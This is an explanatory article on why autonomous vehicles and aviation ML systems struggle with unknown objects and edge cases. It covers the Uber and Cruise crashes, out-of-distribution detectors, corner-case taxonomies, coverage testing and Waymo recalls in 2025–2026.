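| Deer | 0, 1, 2 | 9.0%, 24.5%, 66.5% | Pedestrian |
| Sofa | −1, −4, −5 | 93.6%, 4.7%, 1.7% | Vehicle |

The deer's 66.5% is low enough to suggest doubt, but the sofa that has fallen off a lorry gets 93.6%, the same as the real car. Each of the sofa's scores is seven points below the car's, so it matched every label worse, but softmax depends only on the differences between scores. Subtracting 7 from every score divides the top and bottom of the softmax fraction by the same number, which cancels out. *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* (De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues, 2026) identifies this property as one reason why confidence is an unreliable way to detect unknown objects. Hein and colleagues proved that confidence tends to 1 far from the training data, but this problem can also occur closer to it.

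Developers can add a label called "other". They then need training examples for it and a rule for how the rest of the software handles objects given that label. Uber's test cars had such a label in 2018, and the rule attached to it contributed to a fatal accident.

### Tempe, 2018: a new label erased the old path

On the evening of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The automated system was driving, with an operator in the driver's seat to supervise it. The US National Transportation Safety Board's investigation report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), describes how the software predicted where an object would go.

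The software predicted an object's path from its past positions and a goal that depended on its label. For a vehicle in a traffic lane, for example, the goal was to continue along that lane. Whenever the label changed, the software discarded the past positions. An object labelled "other" had no goal, so the software treated it as stationary. Pedestrians away from a crosswalk had no goal either. The software could still predict a crossing from their measured speed if it continuously labelled them as pedestrians, but it never labelled the woman as a pedestrian.

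| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between the next lane and stationary |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
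| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The sensors detected her 4.4 seconds before the software registered an emergency. The NTSB calculated that full braking could have stopped the car in 2.1 seconds. Her successive positions should have shown steady movement towards the car's lane whatever label the software gave her, but it kept discarding them.

The label set made the problem worse because a person pushing a bicycle has features of two categories, although the correct label, "pedestrian", was available. The larger fault was in the path prediction, which depended on a stable label and did not properly account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Such crossings were not rare. Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, operators told investigators that they met pedestrians crossing this way, and Uber trained its operators for such crossings.

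Several other safeguards failed or were missing. At 1.2 seconds before impact, avoiding the crash required harder braking than the system's limit of 7 metres per second squared. In such situations the software delayed braking for one second, because Uber was concerned that false alarms could cause violent manoeuvres. After the delay, the software still did not brake hard, because its designers allowed hard braking only to prevent a collision, not to reduce its severity. It sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually 0.2 seconds before impact. Uber had also switched off Volvo's own emergency braking to avoid possible radar interference.

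The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause. She was streaming a video on her phone and looked back at the road only about a second before impact. An attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to start braking or steering. The NTSB also listed Uber's inadequate safety culture, the pedestrian's crossing while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's weak oversight as contributing factors.

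Uber later changed the software to keep past positions when a label changes and to account for people crossing the road anywhere. In a simulation of the crash, a newer version labelled the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before the original impact, predicted her path and stopped in time. Because that version also got the label right, the simulation doesn't show whether keeping past positions alone would have saved her.

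### San Francisco, 2023: the wrong kind of collision

In the second accident, the relevant categories were types of collision. On October 2, 2023, a human driver in a Nissan hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi ran over her, stopped, and then drove on with her underneath. Cruise (2024) published an investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which focused on the company's dealings with regulators, and a technical analysis by the engineering firm Exponent.

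The taxi's software tracked the woman correctly as a pedestrian until the Nissan hit her. After that it lost track of her intermittently, and it last labeled her correctly 0.3 seconds before the taxi reached her. The taxi still braked, because the software had detected occupied space ahead, but it hit her at 30 km/h. According to Exponent, the software sent the brake command 0.25 seconds before contact. To avoid hitting her, it would have had to send the command at least 0.78 seconds before contact, just as she landed in the lane.

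The software classified each collision as being at the front, rear, left or right of the vehicle, then used this location, the type of object and other data to estimate severity and choose a manoeuvre. After a frontal collision with a person, the taxi should have made an emergency stop and stayed where it was. The software determined the location of the impact from the object's tracked position just before it. But the woman was lying so close to the taxi that its laser sensors could detect little more than her raised leg, and the track was wrong. The software recorded a side impact, for which the assigned manoeuvre was to pull over into the outermost lane.

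The taxi was already in the outermost lane, but an error in its digital map mislabelled the edge of that lane, so the software did not accept the location as a stopping place. The taxi moved off about 0.05 seconds after stopping and dragged the woman about 6 metres at up to 12 km/h. It stopped again only because her body caused a wheel to slip, which the software registered as a vehicle fault.

According to Exponent's analysis, the unstable object label did not affect the pull-over. After a collision, the software treated every object that was not a vehicle or similarly large as a vulnerable road user, whether or not it had a more specific label. This rule handled the unknown object well. The failure came from a different set of four labels, which included the correct one, "front". The software selected the wrong label on poor evidence, and that label triggered a manoeuvre that was dangerous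 if the label was wrong.

Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, puts more weight on the design of the response. Remote staff connected to the taxi within five seconds of the impact, but by then it was already pulling over. If it had waited briefly for them, the software's mistake would have been far less harmful. Koopman also disputes that the first impact was beyond the taxi's control. The taxi had tracked both the woman standing in the next lane and the Nissan approaching her, but did not account for the possibility that they might collide. Exponent, which Cruise had hired, accepted that this failure contributed, but concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably not have avoided hitting her either. It also found that an attentive driver would not have driven on afterwards.

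Cruise's chief executive called the accident an "edge case" when the company decided to keep its fleet running. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) estimated that the fault could lead to a collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. The company recalled the software on 950 vehicles and reported that the taxi would have stayed still with the update.

### Leaving room for the unknown

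Scheirer and colleagues formalised the general problem as open-set recognition in 2013, years before either accident, as *Collective decision for open set recognition* (2018) recounts. In open-set recognition, a classifier may meet classes in use that were absent from its training, and it has to reject them as well as sort the known ones. A conventional classifier divides the whole space of possible inputs among its known classes, as *Managing the unknown* (2023) explains. It therefore assigns any input from a new class to one of the known ones.

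*Towards Open World Recognition* (2014) defines a class's open space risk as the fraction of the space assigned to that class that lies far from any known example. If "pedestrian" covers a region of size 10 and only 2 of that lies near training examples, the open space risk is 8/10. Training minimises a weighted sum of this risk and the error on the training examples. The error term is needed because a classifier that drew its borders too tightly would reject many real pedestrians.

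The first method, the 1-vs-Set machine, shrank each class's region from everything on one side of a plane to a slab between two parallel planes. The slab was still infinite in the other directions, so some open space risk remained. Later methods restricted each class to a bounded region.

*Recent Advances in Open Set Recognition* (2018) also describes a measure of how open a test is, usually calculated as 1 − √(2 × training classes / (classes to recognise + test classes)). With three classes in training, the same three to recognise and ten in the test, openness is 1 − √(6/13), or 0.32. If the test contains only the three known classes, openness is zero. The measure is useful for comparing laboratory tests, but it can't be calculated for a real road because nobody can count the classes of object that might appear there.

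### A detector step by step

Many current methods leave the classifier unchanged and add an out-of-distribution detector. The detector scores each input and rejects any that score below a threshold. The simplest score is the highest softmax confidence. In the table of invented scores, a 90% threshold would reject the deer but accept the sofa.

NegLabel is a more elaborate detector for vision-language models, which can compare an image with any written word. Such a model turns both the image and the word into long lists of numbers, trained so that matching pairs point in similar directions. Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026), in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, give the calculation, which runs as follows:

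1. Measure the similarity between the image and the name of each known class. Suppose a photograph of a deer scores 0.18 for "vehicle", 0.19 for "bicycle" and 0.21 for "pedestrian".
2. Do the same for a list of negative labels, which are words for things outside the label set. NegLabel takes them from WordNet, a database of English words, and keeps those least similar to the known names. Suppose the list contains "deer", with a similarity of 0.28, and "sofa", with 0.17.
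3. Divide each similarity by 0.01 and raise e to the power of the result. This exaggerates small differences, so 0.28 counts for about 1,100 times as much as 0.21.
4. Add up the results for the known names and divide by the total for all the words. For the deer, the answer is about 0.1%.
5. Reject the image if this share is below the threshold. Developers often choose a threshold that accepts 95% of a sample of known images.

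If "deer" were missing from the negative labels, the share would rise from 0.1% to 98.5% and the detector would accept the deer as a known object. NegLabel can therefore flag things the classifier wasn't trained on, but it relies on a second list of labels chosen in advance.

### How often detectors miss unknown objects

Researchers usually report the share of unknown images that a detector wrongly accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of the known ones. Lower values of this measure, called FPR95, are better. Another measure, AUROC, is the probability that a random known image scores higher than a random unknown one, so guessing gives 0.5.

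Detectors have improved a lot on unknown images that look quite different from the known ones. *Catalyst* (2026) reports results on six sets of unknown images for a network trained on CIFAR-10 (small pictures in ten classes). On average, softmax confidence wrongly accepted 58% of the unknown images, compared with 21% for a newer detector called SCALE. With the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, the averages were 80% and 48%. The paper's own method was only marginally better than SCALE when the unknown classes were similar to the known ones.

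Rozumnyi and colleagues built a much harder test from labelling mistakes in ImageNet-1k, a standard image collection with 1,000 categories. People had assigned some of its validation images to a known category although they belong to none. For example, a Denison barb, a small fish, was labelled as an electric ray. The test contains 655 of these images. The researchers combined each of eight classifiers trained or fine-tuned on ImageNet with each of 21 detectors, and the best pair wrongly accepted 64.4% of the images. Even when vision-language models were included, no combination got below 51%. These images are an unusually hard sample, since they had already misled people and more than half show a close relative of a known class. The results are therefore better evidence of how systems handle an unfamiliar type of bicycle than of how they handle a sofa on a motorway.

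People also found it hard to decide whether an image belonged to any category. The researchers started with 2,597 images that an earlier review had not assigned to any of the 1,000 categories. Trained annotators, using image searches and descriptions from an AI model, found a matching category for 962 of them and could not settle on an answer for another 980. Of the 474 images that the earlier reviewers had marked as outside all the categories, 42% contained an object that belonged to one.

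A detector that does well on one set of images may do poorly on another. De la Jara and colleagues tested seven detectors on 17 collections of known images, and each detector wrongly accepted more than 80% of the unknown images for at least one collection. They traced much of the variation to two kinds of evidence, level and sharpness. Level is how strongly an image matches its best label, and sharpness is how far that label stands out from the rest. In the table of invented scores, the sofa has a low level but the same sharpness as the car. For a collection of bird photographs, a detector based on level wrongly accepted 2% of unknown images and one based on sharpness accepted 23%, but on ImageNet the sharpness detector did better.

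De la Jara and colleagues therefore propose using both. Their method ranks an image against known images on level, sharpness and the original detector's score, then uses the lowest of the three ranks. The sofa's level alone would be enough for the method to reject it. For the sharpness detector, the method cut the average share of wrongly accepted images from 42.6% to 30.5%, which is still high for a safety function.

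A mistake in building the test can also produce a false result. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) describes a detector with an AUROC of 0.326, worse than guessing, on a standard set of documents. The supposedly unknown class had been in the training data. Once the researchers removed it from training, the AUROC for the same class was 0.911.

Detectors also raise false alarms. Suppose one object in 1,000 is unknown, and a detector misses 64.4% of unknown objects and wrongly flags 5% of known ones. Out of 100,000 objects, it would correctly flag about 36 of the 100 unknown ones, but it would also flag 4,995 known ones. Fewer than 1% of its alarms would be genuine. A car that braked hard at every alarm would endanger the traffic behind it. A similar concern led Uber to delay its emergency braking.

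### Detecting an obstacle without naming it

A car can avoid an object without classifying it. Laser sensors and radar measure where the object is, and software can mark that space as occupied. Cruise's taxi braked for the pedestrian this way after its classification of her had become unreliable. Koopman counts this braking among the things that went right.

Cameras can also help find objects outside the system's categories. A segmentation network assigns a label to every pixel, and anomaly segmentation separates the pixels of known objects from those of unknown ones. *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases* describes methods that measure the network's uncertainty for each pixel and group the uncertain pixels into separate objects. Many such methods need examples of unknown objects during training, so their results may depend on how well those examples represent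 the objects the car later encounters.

Uber's system had detected an unnamed object too, when it labelled the woman "other", but the software assumed that the object would stay where it was. Detecting an object without naming it is therefore useful only if the software also tracks the object's movement and allows for that movement to continue. Position and speed are enough to predict movement a short time ahead. A name helps with predictions further ahead, because a parked car and a child standing at the kerb are both stationary but not equally likely to enter the road.

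### Open vocabulary and the choice of response

Developers can add a category to a vision-language model by typing a word, but in the common zero-shot arrangement the model still compares the image with a list and applies softmax to the results, so the forced choice remains. A longer list makes a suitable name more likely but also changes how detectors behave. De la Jara and colleagues found that as they added ImageNet classes, a detector based on level did worse relative to one based on sharpness. Compared with the plain sharpness detector, NegLabel's negative words reduced the share of wrongly accepted images by 13 percentage points on ImageNet but increased it by 38 points on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits.

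Language models can also suggest the extra words. *Vision Also You Need* (2026) uses a language model to generate initial categories and a second model, which can process both images and text, to propose labels for unknown objects. This saves people from writing the list, but the system can still miss an object if neither model suggests a label for it.

A model that writes a free description does not have to choose from a fixed list of categories. It could output "woman pushing a bicycle", though the description could still be wrong. The car would then have to turn the description into one of a few actions, such as braking, steering around the object or continuing. A wrong label may do no harm if it still leads to the right action, as when the car stops for a deer it has labelled a pedestrian. But if the car labels a sofa a vehicle and predicts that the sofa will keep moving with the traffic,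 it may brake too late.

An open vocabulary would probably have helped in Tempe, provided the software also had a rule for people crossing outside a crosswalk. In San Francisco, a more accurate label for the woman would not have stopped the car from pulling over, because the software already treated unclassified objects as people. The software needed to determine where she was, or keep the car still while her location was uncertain.

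A small, fixed set of responses helps because engineers can examine what each one does when the classification behind it is wrong, then choose the one that does least harm under uncertainty. Staying still can also do harm, since a stationary taxi can block traffic or an ambulance. Koopman suggests that criticism of earlier robotaxis stranded in San Francisco's streets may have encouraged the design that moved the car so quickly.

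## Can all edge cases be listed in advance?

Engineers can list every combination of conditions only if a system has a handful of inputs and they divide each input into a limited number of ranges. A driverless car has few enough responses to examine one by one, but it may meet far more situations. For a car that relies on cameras, engineers can list kinds of situation and test examples of each. Both lists include only the conditions that somebody thought of.

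### Five levels of unusual situation

In *Corner Cases for Visual Perception in Automated Driving* (2021), Breitenstein, Termöhlen and colleagues give examples for a taxonomy they introduced in 2020. They use "corner case" broadly, for any relevant object or situation that the system cannot predict, so many of their examples have only one unusual condition. The taxonomy covers camera images and has five levels, starting with the cases that should be easiest to detect.

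| Level | What is unusual | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel | Part or all of the image itself | A leaf on the windscreen; glare at the end of a tunnel |
| Domain | The general appearance of the surroundings | Piles of snow; traffic on the left after a trip through the Channel Tunnel |
| Object | A kind of object absent from the training data | A bear in a residential street |
| Scene | The location or number of familiar objects | A fallen tree on the road; a demonstration |
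| Scenario | A course of events over several images | A person stepping out from behind a parked trailer |

The scenario level includes situations that remain risky even though the training data covers them, such as overtaking a cyclist. It also includes harmless situations that are new to the system, such as joining a motorway when the training data contained lane changes and turns but no motorway entries.

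Heidecker, Breitenstein and colleagues (2021), in *An Application-Driven Conceptualization of Corner Cases for Perception in Highly Automated Driving*, extended the taxonomy to cars with several kinds of sensor. *One Ontology to Rule Them All* (2022) reproduces their table, which has separate rows for cameras, laser sensors and radar. The table splits the pixel level into hardware faults, such as a dead pixel, and physical effects, such as dirt on the lens. *Description of Corner Cases in Automated Driving* (2021) groups the levels into three layers, which cover the sensor, the content of the scene and how events unfold.

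Developers can use the examples as a guide to recording situations that their data lack, as Breitenstein and colleagues intend. They can also simulate many variations of one described case. But the taxonomy lists kinds of situation, and Breitenstein and colleagues accept that the number of individual cases is infinite. For example, a lion could replace the bear, and either animal could appear at night or in snow.

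The examples also reflect what people find unusual. Breitenstein and colleagues include a rush-hour traffic jam among the scene-level anomalies. *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases* points out that some automated driving systems from BMW and Daimler operate only in traffic jams. An empty road would be unusual for those systems.

### Known and unknown hazards in ISO 21448

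ISO 21448, the standard on hazards that arise without any component breaking, sorts scenarios into four areas by whether the developers know about them and whether they are hazardous.

Suppose a car's software sometimes mistakes the reflection of a red light on a wet road for the brake lights of a vehicle ahead, and brakes hard. Until somebody notices, the scenario is unknown and hazardous. It becomes known when a test driver reports it. The engineers then change the software or restrict the car to dry roads. Once they have evidence that the hard braking no longer occurs, the scenario counts as known and not hazardous.

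The aim is to shrink the known and unknown hazardous areas until the remaining risk is acceptable. Manufacturers can test known hazards directly, but they have to search for unknown ones, for example by driving in varied conditions or running randomised simulations. ISO 21448 does not require them to empty the unknown hazardous area. Nobody could prove that it was empty, since engineers who find nothing new may have searched in the wrong places. The four areas also have no units, so manufacturers cannot use them to measure how much remains to be found.

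### Dividing the operational design domain into cells

In Issue 02 of its guidance, EASA, the European aviation regulator, anticipates that applicants will show that their test data cover the whole ODD "with the necessary level of completeness and representativeness". One method it suggests is to divide each operating parameter into ranges, which splits the ODD into multidimensional boxes, and then count the data points in each box. EASA does not specify the size of the boxes, and it adds that judging completeness usually takes extensive expert work. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) notes that no regulatory guidelines yet prescribe the tools or methods for meeting such objectives.

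Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, turned the grid into a procedure with a strict criterion, which is that at least one test must fall in every relevant cell. They tried it on VerticalCAS, a system that advises pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. The calculation ran as follows:

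1. They divided the difference in altitude into 100 ranges, the vertical speed of each aircraft into 32, and the time until the closest approach into 60. The system's previous advice could take nine values. Multiplying these numbers gives 55,296,000 cells.
2. They merged the nine values of the previous advice into one and assumed that the other aircraft flew level. This left 100 × 32 × 60 = 192,000 cells.
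3. They removed cells in which the aircraft were too far apart vertically to come into conflict in time. The pilot's own aircraft can climb or descend at up to 3,200 feet per minute, or 53 feet per second, and a near-collision means a vertical gap of less than 100 feet. With 10 seconds left, a gap of more than about 633 feet is therefore safe.
4. They removed cells in which the aircraft were moving apart vertically, which left 76,416.
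5. They compared these cells with 1.97 million rows of data from earlier simulations.

The data covered only 2,001 of the 76,416 cells, or 2.62%. Before the removals in steps 3 and 4, the same data had occupied 6,455 cells, with an average of about 305 rows in each. The earlier simulations were not designed for coverage, and many of their rows repeated similar conditions. The procedure also lists the empty cells, which engineers can use to build new scenarios. One simulated encounter passes through many cells as the two aircraft approach each other, so filling all 76,416 looks feasible.

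However, the largest reduction, 99.7%, came from step 2. Real aircraft do climb and descend, so a complete set of tests on the remaining cells would still leave out many real encounters. Step 4 is also questionable. An aircraft descending away from another can start to climb again, possibly on bad advice from the system. The coverage criterion would not require a test for that error, because step 4 removed the cells where it begins.

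A test in a cell shows only that engineers tried those conditions. The model may have given the wrong answer, or may give one elsewhere in the same cell. Stefani and colleagues therefore call coverage necessary but not sufficient for safety.

The grid also depends on the limits engineers set for it. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a takeoff system whose designers specify speeds up to Mach 0.4 (40% of the speed of sound). Heavy cargo aircraft can often exceed this during takeoff, so the real range might extend to Mach 0.5. Engineers could fill every cell up to Mach 0.4 without testing any takeoff at higher speeds.

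Edge cases in images are even harder to list. The landing aid's eight parameters include weather and brightness, but one image may show a forest behind the runway while another in the same cell shows a car park. EASA accepts that nobody can codify all possible image backgrounds.

### Trillions of combinations, thousands of pairs

VerticalCAS has only five parameters. A system with 20 parameters, each divided into five ranges, has 5²⁰ combinations, or about 95 trillion. At one test per second, a computer would need about 3 million years to run them all. Removing 60% as irrelevant, as steps 3 and 4 did for VerticalCAS, would still leave 38 trillion.

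Pairwise testing is an alternative that needs far fewer tests. It requires every range of each parameter to occur at least once with every range of each other parameter. Twenty parameters form 190 pairs, and each pair has 5 × 5 = 25 combinations of ranges, which makes 4,750 in total. Each test sets all 20 parameters and so covers 190 of these combinations. Full coverage therefore takes at least 25 tests, and standard methods need well under a hundred.

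EASA's guidance includes a similar requirement. Besides test data that cover the whole ODD, EASA anticipates an evaluation of the model's performance "with a coverage of all pairs of ODD parameters". Applicants could meet the pairwise requirement with a modest number of tests. If "the whole ODD" means every combination of ranges, as Stefani and colleagues interpret it, applicants could cover it for a system with 20 parameters only by using very coarse ranges or drastic simplifications.

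Testing pairs of conditions can reveal problems that tests of single conditions miss. *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases* describes an experiment that tested two obstacle-detection networks on road images combining small obstacles, such as lost cargo, with simulated fog. With the detection threshold set to find 95% of the obstacle pixels, light fog raised the share of ordinary pixels that one network wrongly flagged from 26% to 45%. The other network's share stayed at about 16%.

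Pairwise testing can miss failures that require three or more particular conditions. The 20 parameters have 142,500 combinations of three ranges, and each test covers 1,140 of them, so 50 tests cover at most 40%. If a failure occurs only when five parameters are each in one particular range, the chance that 50 tests include it is roughly 1.6%.

The method comes from conventional software testing, where most faults depend on the values of only one or two parameters. Engineers have less reason to assume this about a neural network, because its output can depend on many inputs at once.

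### Why fixing cases one by one can stall

A count of combinations doesn't show how often each one occurs. Suppose there are 10,000 types of unusual situation, and a car meets each of them once in 100 million miles on average. Any one type hardly matters, but together they occur once every 10,000 miles. A fleet that drives a million miles a week would meet about 100 such situations every week, most of them of different types.

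One response is to fix each type of unusual situation the first time it occurs. How much this helps depends on how many types there are. In every case in the table, unusual situations initially occur at a total rate of once per 10,000 miles, and engineers can permanently fix a type after one encounter.

| Number of types | Miles between encounters with a given type | Share of types met after 100 million miles | Miles between unfixed situations by then |
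|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 million | 63% | 27,000 |
| 100,000 | 1 billion | 10% | 11,000 |
| 1 million | 10 billion | 1% | 10,100 |

A distribution has a heavy tail when very rare types of situation together account for a large share of all encounters. In *The Heavy Tail Safety Ceiling* (2018), Koopman argued that with a million such types, fixing nearly 10,000 problems would make unfixed situations only 1% less frequent. Each fix removes so little of the total that progress stalls, however hard the engineers work.

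The argument assumes that each fix helps with only one type, but some fixes are much broader. If a car brakes for any solid object in its lane, the engineers do not need separate fixes for sofas, mattresses and ladders. Learned models can also transfer what they learn. For example, training on strong cyclones in one ocean helped a weather model forecast those in another. How heavy a system's tail is therefore depends partly on how well its fixes generalise and partly on how varied the situations on the road are.

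### Estimating how much is still unseen

Engineers can estimate from their own records how often new types will turn up. The method is the Good–Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing. If a log contains N events, and N₁ of their types occurred exactly once, then the chance that the next event is of a new type is approximately

N₁ / N

To see why, we can leave out each of the N events in turn and check whether its type still occurs in the rest of the log. If the type occurred only once, the omitted event would have been new, so this gives N₁ new events out of N.

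Suppose a test fleet has logged 20 unusual events: seven pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, five double-parked lorries, three cyclists riding against the traffic, two fallen branches, a loose dog, a horse and a mattress. Three types occurred only once, so the chance that the next unusual event is of a new type is about 3/20, or 15%.

The estimate depends on how the engineers group the events. If they count the dog and the horse together as "animal", only the mattress occurs once, and the estimate falls to 5%. The estimate also assumes that future driving resembles past driving, so a log from Phoenix would be of little use for a winter in Oslo. It does not measure how dangerous the unseen types are or how many there are, and it excludes events that the car failed to record.

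Even so, the estimate can show whether fixing cases one by one is likely to work. After 100 million miles, each row of the table above would correspond to a log of about 10,000 events. About 37% of those events would be the only one of their type if there were 10,000 types, and 99% would be if there were a million. An engineer with the million-type log would know that nearly every future event will also be of a new type. Determining whether the remaining failures are rare enough requires far more driving or simulation.

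### Distance from the training data instead of a list

*A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases* proposes using a measurement instead of a list of examples. It defines corner cases by their low density in the training data, so a program can look for them without a person describing them first. The definition covers two main types. In a semantic corner case, something unfamiliar, such as a new kind of animal, appears in an otherwise ordinary image. In a covariate corner case, the objects are familiar but the whole image looks different, for example because of snow or a faulty sensor.

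The researchers tested detectors for the covariate form with a network trained on Cityscapes, a collection of street images without bad weather. The best detectors summarised each image as a list of numbers taken from inside the network, then estimated how common similar lists were in the training data. They achieved an AUROC of about 0.99 or higher on images of Indian roads, simulated rain, and real bad weather and night driving. A simpler detector, which averaged one network's uncertainty over all pixels, scored 0.10 on the Indian roads, far worse than the 0.5 expected from guessing.

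Simulated fog was harder to detect. The best AUROC was about 0.85, and the detectors wrongly accepted more than 60% of the foggy images. In a separate comparison of three fog densities, the detector missed 84% of the images with the thinnest fog but only 7% of those with the thickest. The thinnest fog, which the detector missed most often, also did the least harm. As the fog thickened, the average overlap between the regions one network marked and the correct regions fell from 76% to 68%.

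Other results suggest that unfamiliarity and danger do not always go together. The detectors flagged images from A2D2, another collection of road images, as unfamiliar as easily as they flagged the Indian roads, although the researchers considered A2D2 a minor change. The camera may explain part of the difference. A car that stopped for every unfamiliar image might therefore stop on roads where it could drive well.

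Some hazards are not visible in the image. A street with parked cars looks ordinary even if a child is about to run out from behind one of them. Drivers slow down there because they know this can happen. The researchers leave such cases to future work. Their method also cannot produce a list in advance, because it needs an image to measure. Engineers can use it to search recordings or run it in the car, but cannot use it to foresee an object that no camera has recorded.

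### Conditions that matter to the model

Ryan and McDermid (2024), in *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*, object to organising tests around parameters that people have chosen. People describe driving conditions by fog, rain and road layout, but a network processes arrays of numbers and may respond to other features. They give the example of an object detector that labelled street art on a building as a bus. Engineers could have tested every combination of weather and time of day without discovering that mistake. Fog may also be less of a problem for some models than for people. They argue that adding more edge cases will at best "plug a few more holes" and may create false confidence.

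One proposal is to examine the trained model, find the conditions in which it is unreliable, and describe them in terms safety engineers can use. The engineers would then look for a safeguard elsewhere in the system, and retrain the model only if its unreliability posed a serious risk and they had no better remedy. Retraining is a last resort partly because it may change the conditions in which the model is unreliable, and the engineers would then have to repeat the analysis.

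This is a position paper without an experiment, and Ryan and McDermid say they are unsure how feasible the approach is. The underlying concern is still reasonable, because Stefani and colleagues acknowledge that inputs with different meanings can end up close together inside a network, and that covering the operating parameters does not ensure that the network's internal representation is covered evenly.

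### What lists are still good for

Even if engineers learned exactly what the model responds to, they would still need conditions that people can recognise. A pilot can follow an instruction to use the landing aid only in daylight and clear weather, but not one that depends on how common similar images are in the training data. Regulators also need something they can check. In a paper for aviation authorities, EASA (2026) suggests asking applicants whether their evidence covers "normal, abnormal and edge-case conditions" and how they will detect unexpected behaviour after deployment.

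A list of known cases is also useful each time developers release a new version. Two models with the same average score can behave differently in rare conditions, so the new version may fail in a situation that the old one handled. Repeating the old tests can reveal such failures. Empty cells in a coverage grid show which conditions nobody has tested.

A complete list is realistic for some systems. ACAS X, another collision avoidance system, looks up its advice in precalculated data that are too large to store easily on certified aircraft computers. Werner and colleagues describe research that uses neural networks to compress the data. The networks introduce errors, so researchers have proposed a hybrid design called Safety Net, which saves memory while keeping the stored advice correct. Because the original data are finite, engineers can check the compressed version against every entry.

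## What have driverless taxis in service shown about edge cases?

Nobody can test a driverless taxi in every situation it might meet on the road, so some failures are discovered only in service. There is a detailed public record of such failures at Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, which had about 4,500 driverless cars in the United States in November 2026. A manufacturer that finds a safety defect must report a recall to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator. Because Waymo owns all its cars, a recall usually means a software update or a limit on where they drive.

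The table lists five recalls from December 2025 to November 2026. An earlier recall, described in NHTSA's *Software May Cause Vehicle to Hit Roadway Barrier* (2025), covered 1,212 vehicles.

| Recall | Vehicles | What the cars did | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 (25E084) | 3,067 | Stopped or slowed for a school bus, then moved off too early | Software update |
| May 2026 (26E026) | 3,791 | Slowed for floodwater on faster roads but did not stop | Limits on where and when the cars drive; final remedy pending when Waymo filed |
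| June 2026 (26E035) | 3,871 | Drove into freeway construction zones at speed | Freeway restrictions, then a software update |
| November 2026 (26E086) | 4,488 | Entered closed freeway lanes | No freeway driving; final remedy pending |
| November 2026 (manual traffic control) | 4,488 | Stopped for an officer's hand signals but did not stay stopped | Software update |

### School buses

Texas law requires drivers to stop and wait when a school bus stops with its red lights flashing and its stop arm extended. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars sometimes stopped or slowed for a bus and then drove on while the bus's signals were still active.

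Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces this to an interaction between two parts of the software. An existing feature kept the cars from blocking priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. A release dated August 20, 2025 introduced a new method of predicting what other road users would do. With the new predictions, the software sometimes classified a car that was waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and moved the car on to clear the way. The feature had not caused this behaviour before the release.

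The release reached most of the fleet in mid-September. In the first known event, on September 22, a car slowed to 5 mph (8 km/h) and drove on before the bus had retracted its stop arm. Waymo's engineers found the fault in October while analysing a rise in such events, and the company updated all affected cars between November 5 and 17. It linked 12 traffic citations and no collisions to the fault. NHTSA opened its own investigation on October 17 after media reports, according to its *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025).

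The violations continued. The Austin school district documented 19 in the school year that began in 2025. In one, a car stopped briefly, then moved off while a student was crossing. According to CBT News, five happened in November and another on December 1. Some of the November cars may not yet have had the update, but the December car should have had it. The district asked Waymo to stop driving when children usually board and leave the buses, and Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation, asked the company whether it would.

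An incident in Austin on January 12, 2026, had a different immediate cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account. An empty Waymo car travelling in the opposite direction to the bus was the first vehicle to stop. Three other cars then passed the bus. The Waymo car sent the company's remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth car passed before an agent in Michigan answered "No". The Waymo car then drove past the extended stop arms, and the car behind it followed.

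In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to examine whether an earlier remedy was adequate. Most of the violations the agency had identified came after Waymo reported that the update was complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The update may still have corrected the original fault. In the January incident, the car stopped and waited, and it moved off only after a person gave it the wrong answer. Other violations may have had other causes, which the query is meant to identify.

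Waymo responded that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. The lack of citations is limited evidence of improvement, because a citation depends on someone recording the violation and an officer acting on it. The total number of incidents is not public because NHTSA marked it as confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

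### Floodwater on faster roads

The flood recall followed a single event on April 20, 2026, when an unoccupied Waymo car came to an impassable flooded section of a road with a 40 mph (64 km/h) speed limit. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) says the software detected that the water might be too deep to cross, but the car only slowed and drove on. The Miami Herald's *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* places the event in San Antonio during severe weather.

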